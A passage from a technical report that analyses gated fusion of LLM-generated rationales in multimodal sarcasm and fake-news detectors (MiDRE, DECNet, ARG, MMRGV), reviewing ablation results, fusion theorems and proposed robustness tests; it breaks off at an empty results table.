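The matrix W₁ compresses the joined outputs into a shorter vector, which is why the paper calls the gate a bottleneck. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. W₂ then produces one score for each branch. The layer adds the weighted sum of the branches to what it received from the layer before:

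new state = old state + g₁ · (rationale output) + g₂ · (content output)

The state before the first layer consists of the embeddings of the post's text and the rationales. Every layer only adds to this state, so those embeddings always reach the decoder. Even if every gate nearly shut off the rationale branch, the decoder would still receive the words "the complaint is sincere". The gates limit how much the rationale affects the reading of the image, but they can't keep its words or its verdict out of the classifier.

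After the last layer, the decoder writes "yes" or "no". Training uses only the loss on this answer.

### How much the gate adds

Jana and colleagues tested MiDRE with parts removed or replaced, on the cleaned sarcasm dataset MMSD2.0 and on the original MMSD. Both test sets have 2,409 posts. Multi-view CLIP is an earlier detector that uses the post's text and image but no generated rationale. The table gives accuracy:

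| Version | MMSD2.0 | MMSD |
|---|---|---|
| Full MiDRE | 86.18% | 93.81% |
| Branches added without a gate | 84.84% | 90.55% |
| Simpler, linear gate | 84.89% | 91.11% |
| No content branch | 84.06% | 91.06% |
| No rationale branch | 82.27% | 89.09% |
| Only the rationale from the third prompt | 84.06% | 90.13% |
| Only the image and text rationales | 84.68% | 90.67% |
| Multi-view CLIP | 85.14% | 88.33% |

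On MMSD2.0, MiDRE with rationales but no gate did worse than Multi-view CLIP. Adding the gate improved its result by 1.34 points, or about 32 posts, and put it about 25 posts ahead of Multi-view CLIP.

Varying the weights between posts accounts for almost none of the gain by itself. The linear gate can also do this, yet it beat plain addition by only 0.05 points, or about one post. One possible reason is that a linear gate adds up a separate contribution from each branch, so it can't respond to disagreement between them. The bottleneck gate can respond to combinations, such as one branch pointing to sarcasm while the other doesn't, but it is unknown whether it learned to do so.

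Chance could also account for some of the gain. Jana and colleagues report that MiDRE's lead over the baselines is significant at p < 0.001, but they describe neither the test nor the number of training runs. Their comparison of the two single-branch versions suggests how large the noise is. The rationale-only version was right on 154 posts that the other version got wrong, and the reverse happened on 111 posts. If two equally good systems disagree on 265 posts, the difference in how many they get right has a standard deviation of about 16 posts. By that standard, the leads of 25 and 32 posts are about 1.5 and 2 standard deviations. Gated and ungated versions of the same model may disagree less often, which would make the gate's gain more convincing.

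These counts also put a limit on what choosing between the two versions could achieve. Their accuracies imply that both were right on 1,871 posts and both were wrong on 273, so a perfect choice for every post would give an accuracy of 88.7%. MiDRE was right on 51 more posts than the version with only the rationale branch, out of a possible 111, so its gate may capture almost half of the available benefit. This estimate is rough because Jana and colleagues trained the versions separately, and the full model's branches may behave differently.

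The paper reports that the gate raises F1 on MMSD2.0 from 83.4 to 87.8, a much larger gain than in accuracy, but the full model's figures are inconsistent. With 1,037 sarcastic posts in the test set, its reported precision of 86.6% and recall of 89.0% would mean an accuracy of 89.3%, not the reported 86.2%. Averaging precision and recall over both classes doesn't resolve the mismatch. The figures for the version without the gate are consistent. If the full model's accuracy and recall are right, its precision would be about 81% and its F1 about 85, so the gate would improve F1 about as much as accuracy.

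On MMSD, the gate added 3.26 points, or about 79 posts, which is hard to explain by chance. But hashtags and emojis reveal many of the answers in this dataset, and RoBERTa scored slightly higher than the full MiDRE using only the text. Adding the content branch without a gate also lowered accuracy from 91.06% to 90.55%. The gate may therefore have helped as much by limiting interference from the content branch as by limiting the effect of errors in the rationales.

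### How useful the rationales are

Removing the rationale branch lowered MiDRE's score on MMSD2.0 by 3.91 points, more than any other change in the table. But the remaining version was a weak detector, scoring 82.27%, almost three points below Multi-view CLIP, which uses the same text and image. A rationale can easily help a classifier that gets too little from the image by itself.

The SEAF experiments on sarcasm support this explanation. Wan and colleagues added a complete generated analysis of each post to two classifiers, one that used only text, including words read from the images, and one that also used image features aligned with the text. The analysis raised the text-only classifier's macro-F1 by 1.55 points on MMSD3.0 and 1.09 on MMSD2.0, but lowered the other classifier's by 0.05 and 1.11 points.

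The comparison isn't exact, because SEAF's prompt forbids any judgment about sarcasm, while MiDRE's rationales give reasons for a verdict. A good verdict could help even a classifier with strong image features. But a better content branch could probably have produced part of MiDRE's gain from rationales, without the risk of hallucinated text.

### Whether the gate detects false rationales

Jana and colleagues discuss the gate's values for three posts, all of which MiDRE classified correctly:

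- A photo shows Easter products in a shop, and the writer asks when the Halloween products will arrive. The rationale explains that Easter eggs in January are unusually early. Its branch got a weight of 0.876.
- A post suggests that the Broncos copy a famously excessive football trade. The rationale supplies the history, and its branch got 0.921.
- A post about selfies with filters comes with an ordinary mirror selfie. The rationale finds nothing sarcastic, and its branch got 0.781.

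In all three cases, the rationale was useful and the gate gave its branch most of the weight. That is reasonable, but the danger is that a false rationale could also get a high weight. The paper doesn't report the gate's average values for accurate and hallucinated rationales over the whole test set, which one would need to find out how often this happens. MiDRE also has a gate in every layer, but the paper gives only one value per post and doesn't explain how it combined the values from different layers.

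The paper reports that "noisy" rationales can help, as with the playful dog in the previous section. In another example, a post exaggerates its praise of a seat, and the rationale describes the seat's plain design, which makes the exaggeration easier to notice. These rationales are indirect, but the paper doesn't identify any false detail in them, so the examples don't show that a classifier can safely use hallucinated text. Still, a gate trained to reject every rationale that doesn't directly explain the joke would reject helpful ones like these.

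A gate can also improve accuracy without generated text. The detector by Guo and colleagues reads only the post's text and image. One attention step starts from the text and collects information from the image, another does the reverse, and a gate weights the two results. Replacing this gate with a fixed combination lowered accuracy from 89.66% to 88.34% on MMSD2.0 and from 92.62% to 90.35% on MMSD.

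The gain of 1.32 points on MMSD2.0 is almost the same as MiDRE's 1.34, although this detector uses no rationale. MiDRE's gate could therefore help simply because some posts depend more on the image and others on the text. The absolute scores are less certain than the differences, since Wan and colleagues list two versions of the same detector at only 83.1% and 83.9% on MMSD2.0.

A direct test would change a true rationale into a false one, leave the post unchanged, and record whether the gate lowers the rationale branch's weight. Jana and colleagues do not report such a test.

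### One gate at the end

Luo, Teng and colleagues (2025) use a similar pair of branches in DECNet, a fake news detector described in *Dual-Expert Collaborative Network for Fake News Detection with External Knowledge Integration*. They ask a Qwen model to explain in at most 100 words why a news item is real or fake. The rationale branch processes this explanation together with the item's text and image. The content branch compares the text with the image at three sizes.

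DECNet differs from MiDRE mainly in where it places the gate. Its only gate combines the finished outputs of the two branches just before the final decision. A low weight reduces the influence of everything in the rationale, including its verdict, because the rationale has no other path to the output.

Like MiDRE, DECNet gets no training signal about whether a rationale is true. Its only loss besides the label loss encourages the content branch to produce consistent results for the three image sizes.

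On Weibo, a Chinese dataset, the full model was 91.2% accurate, compared with 89.2% without the content branch and 87.4% without the rationale branch. Simply adding the two branches, without the gate, gave 90.9%, so combining them accounts for most of the improvement and the gate for only 0.3 points. Luo and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varied between training runs, and a difference this small could easily be chance. On Pheme, an English dataset, the full model was 88.6% accurate, compared with 87.9% without the content branch and 87.1% without the rationale branch. They don't report a result without the gate for Pheme.

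The gate improves DECNet much less than it improves MiDRE. Its position might matter, but the two detectors also differ in task, data and encoders. Plain addition can also let a branch's influence vary from post to post without a separate gate, because the branch can learn to output small numbers when its evidence is weak and large ones when it is strong.

More elaborate control can make the classifier perform worse. Wan and colleagues tested a version of SEAF with an extra path for the generated background facts, scaled by a learned reliability score for each post. Macro-F1 fell from 85.96 to 83.88. When the path carried complete analyses instead of background facts, it made almost no difference. The reliability score had its own training loss and the extra path added other components, so this isn't a clean test of label-only gates.

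### When a gate turns into a fixed weight

A formula that allows the weights to vary doesn't guarantee that they will. Shu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation*, tested this on models that mark cancer in scans. Each patient has three types of MRI image, and a gate sets how much each contributes. The researchers put the same gate into two networks, nnU-Net and Mamba, and trained 15 copies of each.

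On average, both networks learned similar weights, with about half the total weight going to one type of image. But the weights hardly changed from patient to patient in nnU-Net, where the standard deviation was 0.0033, compared with 0.0365 in Mamba, about eleven times as large.

Shu and colleagues then replaced each patient's weights with the average weights from the training data, leaving the trained models otherwise unchanged. The nnU-Net models performed the same as before, so their gates had become fixed weights. All 15 Mamba models got worse, by an average of 0.043 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the true cancer region, so their gates had learned something useful about individual patients.

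These gates weight medical images, so the results don't show what a gate for rationales learns. But the same test would work for MiDRE and DECNet without new training. If MiDRE kept its accuracy of 86.18% with average weights, its gates would not be adjusting usefully to individual posts. If accuracy fell, the adjustments would be useful, but they might depend on the type of post rather than the truth of the rationale. Neither paper reports this test, and Shu and colleagues note that researchers seldom inspect their gates' outputs.

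## When a varying weight beats a fixed one

A gate that gives every post almost the same weights, as the gates in nnU-Net did, has no advantage over a fixed weight. Varying the weights can improve a classifier's decisions only if rationales are more reliable for some posts than for others, the gate's input indicates which posts have the more reliable rationales, and the content branch is often right when the rationale is wrong.

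### Three conditions for a useful gate

Suppose half of all posts have ordinary photos and the other half are memes with small captions. The vision-language model's verdict is right for 90% of the photos but only 50% of the memes, or 70% overall. The content branch is right for 80% of both. With fixed weights, the classifier follows the same source whenever the two disagree, so its accuracy is at most 80%, which it gets by following the content branch. A gate that recognizes memes can follow the verdict on photos and the content branch on memes, which raises accuracy to 85%.

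The advantage disappears if any one of the conditions fails:

| Situation | Best fixed weights | Best gate |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 80% | 85% |
| Verdicts are right for 70% of photos and 70% of memes | 80% | 80% |
| The gate's input doesn't distinguish photos from memes | 80% | 80% |
| The content branch is right for only 50% of memes | 70% | 70% |

In the ideal case, the input makes it obvious which source to use. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) proves that fixed weights cannot avoid some error in this case. If two generative models each cover their own kind of text perfectly and the two kinds never overlap, a half-and-half mixture gives every text only half the probability that the right model would. The resulting KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, and no other fixed weights do better in the worst case. A gate that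 reads the input can avoid this error.

Rationales are further from this ideal. Their verdicts clearly vary in quality, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B misjudged about a third of the Harm-C memes in experiments by Wang and colleagues. It is less clear how much the descriptions vary. An average visual evidence score of 73.3 could mean that about a quarter of the statements in every rationale are false, or that most rationales are flawless and a few are full of errors. A weight for the whole rationale is useful if the errors are concentrated in a few rationales. If they are spread across all of them, it would be better to remove individual sentences, as Wan and colleagues do in DIFAR.

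*Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data*, a survey by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2024), treats quality that changes from one example to the next as a separate problem from a source that is weaker on average. Its example is an ordinary camera, which provides less information than a thermal camera when it is dark. A fixed weight can allow for a source that is weaker on average, but it can't give the ordinary camera less weight only in the dark.

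Darkness is easy to detect from the picture itself. A missing source is also easy to detect, and some gates respond to one without special training. In *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, removing the video at test time caused the video gates to close and the audio gates to open. A hallucinated rationale gives no such signal, because it can be as fluent and detailed as an accurate one. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) describes a related weakness in weights based on how strongly a source's features stand out. These weights tend to favor the dominant source, which could easily be a firmly worded rationale for a verdict.

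A gate's weights can vary even if it hasn't found a useful signal. He et al. report standard deviations of 0.151 for the text weight and 0.178 for the image weight in MM-FusionNet, and conclude that the gate depends on context. It does, but the weights could vary just as much by following a post's topic or length.

The MiDRE results give a rough idea of how often the content can correct the rationale. When the version without a content branch misjudged a test post, the version without rationales was right only 29% of the time.

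### The covariance between weight and loss

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, express these conditions mathematically. They study classifiers that compute a separate score from each source and add the scores up:

f(x) = Σ wₘ(x) · fₘ(x)

Here fₘ is the score from source m and wₘ is its weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Because the logistic loss is a convex function, the loss of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the losses:

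ℓ(f) ≤ Σ wₘ · ℓₘ

The next step is to average both sides over all posts. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

average loss ≤ Σ [ E(wₘ) · E(ℓₘ) + Cov(wₘ, ℓₘ) ]

The covariance is negative if a source tends to get less weight where its loss is high. Nobody knows the average loss on future posts, so the first theorem uses the loss on the training data and adds two corrections. One is larger for more flexible models, which can fit their training data by chance. The other is M · √(ln(1/δ) / 2N), where M is the number of sources and N the number of training examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

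A fixed weight has zero covariance with its source's loss. The second theorem compares varying weights with fixed ones that have the same averages, assuming that the separate classifiers are equally good in both cases. If no source's weight is positively correlated with its loss, the bound for the varying weights is no higher than the bound for the fixed ones.

Suppose the rationale branch has a loss of 0.2 on half of the posts and 1.4 on the other half, so it gives the correct class a probability of 82% on the first half and 25% on the second. With a fixed weight of 0.5, the weighted losses are 0.10 and 0.70, which average 0.40. If the gate instead gives the good rationales a weight of 0.8 and the bad ones 0.2, the weighted losses are 0.16 and 0.28, which average 0.22. The average weight is still 0.5, so the difference of −0.18 is entirely the covariance between weight and loss.

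Let the content branch have a loss of 0.5 on every post. The table leaves out the two corrections, which are the same in every row:

| Weight for good and bad rationales | Rationale's contribution | Covariance | Content's contribution | Bound | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.22 | −0.18 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.58 | +0.18 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

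With fixed weights, this classifier misclassifies every post that has a bad rationale. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it classifies them all correctly. Reversing the weights makes the gate respond to the wrong signal and raises the loss above what it was without a gate.

The theorem requires the correlation to be zero or negative for every source, including the content. Suppose the content branch has the same losses as the rationale, 0.2 on the easy posts and 1.4 on the hard ones. Lowering the rationale's weight on the hard posts then raises the content's weight where the content also does badly. The rationale's contribution to the loss falls by 0.18, the content's rises by the same amount, and the total stays at 0.80.

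### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem compares upper bounds, and a lower bound doesn't always mean a lower loss. In the following invented example, a positive score means the correct class:

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the rationale | −4 | −1 |
| Score from the content | +8 | +1.2 |
| Combined, fixed weights of 0.5 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Combined, rationale weight of 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B | +5.6 | −0.56 |

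The varying weights meet the conditions of the theorem. They average 0.5, and each source gets less weight on the post where its own loss is higher. The bound falls from 1.40 to 0.95, but the actual average loss rises from 0.39 to 0.51, and the classifier now misclassifies post B. The rationale for B gets a high weight because it is less wrong than the rationale for A, although it is still worse than the content of B. A good gate therefore has to compare the two sources on the same post.

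The proof also covers only the weighting of final scores. MiDRE's gates work inside the layers of an encoder, where later steps transform the result, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The theorem is about loss, and a hallucinated rationale can have a low loss. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an analysis of hateful memes, describes a misogynistic meme that LLaVA correctly called hateful because of a phrase that wasn't in the image. In another case, GPT-4o-mini correctly called a racist meme hateful based on the harmless template and ignored the hateful words. A gate that follows the theorem would give both rationales a high weight. That is fine if only the decision matters, but a high weight isn't evidence that a rationale is accurate, so it would be a mistake to present it to moderators that way.

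### Comparing the sources with each other

In *Predictive Dynamic Fusion*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2024) object that the 2023 bound treats each source separately. They also argue that its other terms change with conditions, so a negative covariance doesn't guarantee a smaller bound. Their bound also includes the covariance between one source's weight and the loss of the others, which should be positive. The rationale should therefore get more weight where the content has a higher loss.

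For two branches whose weights add up to 1, this condition essentially restates one in the 2023 theorem, which already requires the content's weight to fall where the content's loss is high. The rationale's weight must then rise there. The covariance terms in the two bounds also have the same total in this case. Cao and colleagues' bound removes the requirement of equal average weights only by replacing each average weight with 1, which makes the bound looser. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their bound is 1.12, compared with 0.47 for the older one and an actual loss of 0.44.

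The practical change is more useful. Their method, PDF, trains a small network for each source to predict p, the probability that the source's classifier gives to the correct class. A probability is easier to predict than a loss, which has no upper limit. For two sources, the weight of source 1 comes from

belief₁ = p₁ + ℓ₂ / (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂), with ℓ = −log p

The first part is high when the source itself does well, and the second is high when the other source does worse. PDF then lowers the belief of the source whose class probabilities are more evenly spread, and softmax turns the two beliefs into weights.

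With exact values of p and without this last adjustment, the formula gives the rationale a weight of 0.12 on post A and 0.24 on post B. The classifier gets both posts right because the formula compares the sources on the same post.

In real use, nobody knows the correct class, so the gate must use predicted values of p, and the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover prediction errors. Cao and colleagues trained 50 models with different random seeds and checked how often the covariance terms lowered the bound. With the simplest weights, based only on p, and no added noise, the terms lowered it in "greater than 50%" of the models. The full method did better. Because the guarantee may fail in a large minority of trained models, it is more of a design principle than a safeguard. The next section covers MMRGV, a detector that trains its gate on a related target.

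### Results with added noise

Zhang and colleagues' method, QMF, estimates how uncertain each source's classifier is and lowers that source's weight in proportion. The estimate is high when the classifier's scores are spread evenly over the classes. This estimate alone correlated only weakly with the loss, so the researchers added a training penalty that applies when an example with a higher average loss over training gets a higher weight. The average is more informative than the final loss, which approaches zero for almost every training example.

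They measured the correlation between weights and losses on a collection of food photos with text, with and without noise in half of the sources. The table gives its strength, where 1 is a perfect relationship:

| Basis for the weight | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness of the scores | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Highest class probability | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| QMF | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

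Without noise, QMF's weights explain about a quarter of the variation in the losses, and with strong noise they explain about half. The noise makes bad inputs easier to recognize, so the results with noise probably overstate how well the weights would work for hallucinated rationales. Random noise in a photo tends to make a classifier unsure, while a false rationale can make it very sure of the wrong answer. If the rationale branch gives a sarcastic post a 95% probability of being sincere, its uncertainty is low, so an uncertainty-based gate would give the rationale a high weight even though the branch's loss is 3.0.

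The accuracy results have the same limitation. MVSA is a set of social media posts with sentiment labels, which makes it the closest of the test sets to the posts in this report:

| Method | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 75.6% | 69.5% | 47.4% |
| Separate classifiers, fixed weights | 76.9% | 63.5% | 55.2% |
| QMF | 78.1% | 73.9% | 61.3% |
| PDF | 79.9% | 74.4% | 63.1% |

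With moderate noise, fixed weights did worse than ignoring the image, and QMF was more than 10 points better. On clean posts, QMF led by only 1.2 points, or about 6 of the 519 test posts. PDF's lead of 3.1 points is about 16 posts.

Cao and colleagues also separately examined the posts where the image and text classifiers disagreed, since weights matter most there. On MVSA, fixed weights gave the right decision in 61% of these cases, QMF in 73% and PDF in 77%. This is the best evidence here that varying weights can settle disagreements between sources. But a photo and the text posted with it are more independent of each other than a rationale and its post are.

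The results are less convincing for NYU Depth V2, where models recognize rooms from a color image and a depth image. With moderate noise, QMF raised accuracy from 59.6% to 61.6%. A version with the training penalty but without the uncertainty-based weights reached 61.4%, so most of the gain didn't depend on those weights. When Cao and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on QMF, repeated the comparison, fixed weights were slightly more accurate than QMF at every noise level. With moderate noise, fixed weights reached 64.4% and QMF 64.1%, while PDF was more accurate than both, at 65.7%.

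### Learned weights against fixed ones

An August 2026 study by Kenneth and colleagues compares a learned gate with two fixed weighting schemes, keeping the rest of the design the same. Their models classify humor and sarcasm from the words, sound and video of short clips. For each clip, the gate sets a weight for each of these three sources. One fixed scheme bases the weights on how well each source does alone, such as 0.50 for text, 0.30 for audio and 0.20 for video. The other weights all three equally.

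| Dataset and text encoder | Learned | Ranked | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHuSE, BERT | 74.74% | 74.99% | 74.86% |
| MultiHuSE, E5 | 78.06% | 78.52% | 78.02% |
| UR-FUNNY, GloVe | 70.72% | 70.32% | 69.42% |
| MUStARD, BERT | 82.61% | 81.74% | 81.88% |
| MUStARD, E5 | 83.33% | 82.03% | 81.88% |

The learned gate is never more than 1.45 points ahead, which is 10 of the 690 clips in MUStARD, and the ranked weights are slightly better on MultiHuSE. On these two datasets, the standard deviations across the five test folds range from 1.7 to 4.5 points, more than any of the differences. These deviations overstate the uncertainty somewhat, because some folds are harder for all three versions.

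Kenneth and colleagues trained the learned-gate model five times on UR-FUNNY. The runs averaged 69.70%, a full point below the result in the table, so the random seed matters about as much as the type of gate.

In a sample of clips from MultiHuSE, the weight these gates gave to text ranged from 0.02 to 0.97. Such large changes can apparently help about as often as they hurt. Some look sensible. For example, a plain sentence about the date got a low text weight, and the speaker's warm tone decided the class. In other clips the gate was wrong. The joke "Age is of no importance unless you're a cheese" got a text weight of 0.89 although its class depended on the delivery, and the model misclassified it.

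None of these sources is a generated rationale, so the study doesn't rule out a larger benefit for rationales, but its results make it unwise to assume one. MiDRE's gate gains 1.34 points, about the size of the largest differences in this table.

A possible explanation is that the rest of a model adapts to its gate during training. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) examined gates that select which earlier words a small language model attends to. Gates trained together with the model reached a perplexity of 48.7 (lower is better), compared with 49.8 for fixed random gates and 37.3 for full attention. When the researchers instead froze a trained model's attention matrices and trained only the gates, perplexity fell from 46.9 to 37.3 in 500 steps. This suggests training the two branches of a classifier first and the gate afterward, although such a classifier is very different from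 a language model.

Adding a gate can also make the rest of the model worse, although the 2023 theorem assumes it doesn't. In Shu and colleagues' study of prostate scans, three of the gated nnU-Net versions scored significantly lower than the plain network, by 0.036 to 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Mamba, the main gated version scored 0.024 higher.

Only one change helped both networks: blanking out one type of image at random during training. It raised their scores by about 0.02 and requires no gate. A two-stage detector could similarly withhold the rationale from some training posts, so that the classifier learns to decide from the content alone. It is unclear whether this works for rationales, but it is easy to try and supports the third condition for a useful gate.

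### Tests with false, shifted and hostile rationales

Zhang et al. and Cao et al. corrupted the original images, sound or text. To test whether the gate protects against hallucination, researchers would need to corrupt the rationale instead and record its weight and the final decision, once with the gate and once with fixed average weights.

The simplest test is to replace each post's rationale with one from another post that received the same verdict from the vision-language model. Otherwise, the verdict could change along with the description. If the gate responds to how well the rationale fits the post, the weight it gives the rationale should fall sharply. This is a low bar, because a rationale about a football match attached to a photo of cabs is much easier to detect than one that gets a single important detail wrong.

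A harder test changes one statement in the rationale. In the cab example, one version would add a dog and another would replace the full street with an empty one. The dog is false but harmless, so a gate trained only on labels is unlikely to respond to it. The empty street should lower the weight. A third version should make a true change of the same length, to check that the gate is responding to the error and not just to the edit. If the empty street changes the decision but not the weight, the gate has failed to limit the damage from a false statement.

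Another test is to replace the vision-language model after training. The cues the gate learned may then no longer indicate a bad rationale, so the covariance in the theorem could shrink to zero or become positive. The test should use both a better and a worse model, because the gate could also give too little weight to improved rationales.

Shu and colleagues did a comparable test with medical images, using scans from a second collection without retraining. nnU-Net correctly cleared almost no healthy patients with or without the gated design, while Mamba cleared 28% without it and 31% with it. The design improved a combined measure of detection by 0.047 for nnU-Net and 0.101 for Mamba. It had lowered nnU-Net's score on the original collection, so performance on familiar data didn't predict performance on new data. The design also included separate encoders and the random blanking of images,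 so the gate may not have caused the improvement.

Hostile inputs are a more serious problem, because the theorems describe averages over posts from the same distribution as the training data. Someone who wants a false or hateful post to pass can choose an unusual one. Experiments by Khayatan and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues show that misleading captions and distracting instructions can make vision-language models describe things that aren't there. An attacker only needs to find posts that get through, which doesn't require knowing how the gate works.

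In the example with losses of 0.2 and 1.4, suppose an attacker causes the model to write bad rationales that have all the signs of good ones. The gate gives them a weight of 0.8, and the average loss on these hostile posts is 1.18, compared with 0.88 for fixed weights of 0.5. The classifier with the gate and the one with fixed weights both get the posts wrong, but the one with the gate is more confident. Its average loss over all posts stays below that of the fixed-weight classifier until about 35% of posts are hostile, so an overall score would hide the problem. Researchers need to report results for hostile posts separately and test the gate against attacks they developed after training it.

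## Training the gate to predict whether the rationale is right

A gate trained only on the final decision gets no direct signal about which rationales are unreliable. Researchers can provide that signal because they know both the true label and the rationale's verdict for every training post. They mark a rationale as right if the two match and wrong if they don't, then train the classifier to predict this mark as an extra task. The classifier can then estimate whether the verdict on a new post is right without the true label.

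If the estimates are good, the gate can give rationales less weight where they do badly, as the covariance condition from the previous section requires. The method also keeps wrong rationales in the training data, whereas Zhu and colleagues removed them when training LLaMA-2.

### ARG and its text-only adviser

Hu, Sheng and colleagues used this signal in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor* (2024) to detect fake news from text alone. They first tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on Chinese posts from the Weibo21 dataset and English celebrity news from GossipCop. GPT-3.5's best macro-F1 scores were 0.725 on Weibo21 and 0.702 on GossipCop. BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018, reached 0.753 and 0.765 after training on the task.

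Hu and colleagues then sorted 500 of GPT-3.5's rationales from each dataset by type of argument. Verdicts based on facts were less accurate than those based on writing style or common sense. For example, one fake post claimed that a party congress had lowered the marriage age to 18, and GPT-3.5 wrongly confirmed that Chinese law allows marriage at 18. They left factual analysis out of their system because of such factual errors.

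They also calculated that choosing a correct source whenever at least one was right, from among BERT and GPT-3.5's verdicts on style and common sense, would give macro-F1 scores of 0.908 and 0.878. This ceiling is generous because the question has only two possible answers, so whenever two sources disagree, one of them must be right. A simple majority vote scored 0.735 and 0.724, worse than BERT alone.

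Their system, ARG, tries to learn when GPT-3.5 is reliable. One BERT encodes the news and another encodes the rationales. Attention in both directions between them produces two vectors for each rationale. The first contains information from the rationale that is relevant to the news, and the second contains information from the news that is relevant to the rationale. One small network uses the first vector to predict whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right, and another uses it to set a weight for the second vector. The classifier combines the weighted vectors with the news.

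ARG scored 0.784 on Weibo21 and 0.790 on GossipCop, compared with 0.767 and 0.777 for a classifier that simply joined the features of the news and the rationales. Without the part that evaluates the rationales, ARG still scored 0.781 and 0.782. Evaluating the rationales therefore added 0.003 and 0.008 to the scores, and the difference in accuracy amounted to only about six articles in each test set.

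### A version that needs no rationale

Hu and colleagues also built ARG-D, which needs only the news article to classify it. ARG-D starts with ARG's trained news encoder and classifier. It adds a block that learns to reproduce, from the article alone, the combined vector that ARG computes from the article and the rationales.

ARG-D scored 0.771 and 0.778, a little over a point below ARG but 1.8 and 1.3 points above plain BERT. It also did slightly better than the classifier that joined real rationales to the news. ARG-D receives no new rationales after training, so new hallucinations can't affect its predictions, although it could have learned bad patterns from false rationales during training.

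The two versions can also work together. When ARG-D handled most of the articles and passed the 23% it was least sure about to ARG, macro-F1 was 0.784, the same as using ARG for everything. The 23% figure comes from a curve of test results, so a team would need to set its cutoff on other data. This arrangement is attractive if hallucination is a concern, because most decisions don't depend on a new rationale.

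### Three rationales in MMRGV

MMRGV extends the idea to posts with images. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Toward Multimodal Fake News Detection by Multi-perspective Rationale Generation and Verification* (2026), prompt the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B for three rationales about each post:

| Rationale | What Qwen2-VL examines | What the classifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Text | dates, sources, logic, tone | the post's text |
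| Match between image and text | times, places, people, events | the post's text and a generated caption |
| Image | watermarks, splicing, other tampering | features of the image |

Each rationale has its own verdict of "real", "fake" or "undetermined". The correctness label is 1 if the verdict matches the truth and 0 if it is wrong or undetermined. An undetermined verdict therefore counts as a failure even when the image doesn't give enough evidence to decide.

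The caption in the second row is a weak point because Qwen2-VL generates it, so this comparison doesn't rely only on the original post. If the model misidentifies football fans as protesters in both the caption and the rationale, the two will match and the mistake will look confirmed.

Let R be the encoded rationale and X the encoded content for one row of the table. The system uses the attention formula from the first section in both directions, as ARG does:

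R′ = Attention(R, X, X)

X′ = Attention(X, R, R)

The queries come first in each bracket. R′ therefore contains content selected by the rationale, and X′ contains parts of the rationale selected by the content. Two small networks then turn X′ into two numbers between 0 and 1:

estimated correctness = σ(MLP₁(X′))

gate = σ(MLP₂(X′))

σ is the function logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability, and MLP is a few ordinary network layers. The system averages R′ over the rationale's tokens and multiplies the result by the gate. The final classifier receives the three gated vectors and an ungated vector for the post's text.

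In these equations, the rationale's words have no direct path to the final classifier. They affect which parts of the content the classifier receives and how strongly, so a false sentence has less direct influence than in MiDRE, where the rationale's embeddings always reach the classifier. But the image reaches the classifier only through the gated vectors. If the gate closes because the image rationale is false, it also blocks the image features that could have corrected the mistake.

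### Learning from rare mistakes

Most of the verdicts are right, so a predictor could do well on the extra task by almost always answering "right". Chen and colleagues therefore use a focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the predictor already handles well. If p is the estimated chance that a verdict is right, the loss, leaving out a factor that balances the two classes, is

- −(1 − p)^γ · log p for a right verdict
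- −p^γ · log(1 − p) for a wrong verdict

Suppose nine out of ten verdicts are right and the predictor gives every one of them a 90% chance. With ordinary loss, where γ is 0, the nine right verdicts contribute 29% of the total loss. With γ at 2, a common choice, they contribute about 0.5%, so training concentrates on the wrong verdict. The output is then no longer a true probability. Given no information except that 90% of verdicts are right, a predictor would minimize its loss with an output of about 0.70.

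MMRGV trains on two more tasks. Training starts with one that makes the embeddings of an image and its rationale more similar, but only if Qwen2-VL's verdict was right. The other is to predict that verdict from the rationale, so that the encoder learns which verdict the rationale supports.

### What the correctness label trains

The gate is only indirectly connected to the correctness prediction, although the paper describes the module as reweighting rationales "based on their predicted correctness". The predictor and the gate share the input X′ but have separate parameters. The correctness label can change the features in X′, but it doesn't train the gate's own layers, which learn from the final decision. The predictor can therefore give a 20% chance that the verdict is right while the gate stays at 0.9. ARG also keeps the predictor and the gate separate in this way.

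Closing the gate when the rationale's verdict is probably wrong would throw away useful information. With two classes, knowing that a verdict is wrong reveals the right answer. If the verdict is "fake" and has only a 10% chance of being right, the post has a 90% chance of being real.

Predicting whether a verdict is right is nearly the same task as classifying the post, because the true label and the verdict together determine the correctness label, and MMRGV already trains on both. The correctness label could still help the network learn useful features, but it isn't an independent check on the rationale.

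On GossipCop, predicting whether the rationale is right is almost the same task as predicting whether the article is real. Qwen2-VL by itself calls only about 3.5% of these articles fake, as calculated from its precision and recall, although 22% are. If the verdicts in its rationales follow the same pattern, nearly all the correct verdicts are on real articles and most of the wrong ones are on fake articles.

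### Results on three datasets

Chen and colleagues compared MMRGV with other detectors, including ARG, which they reran with rationales from Qwen2-VL. RoBERTa uses only the post's text. FSRU, an earlier detector, uses text and image but no rationales. The scores are macro-F1:

| Method | Weibo | Twitter | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
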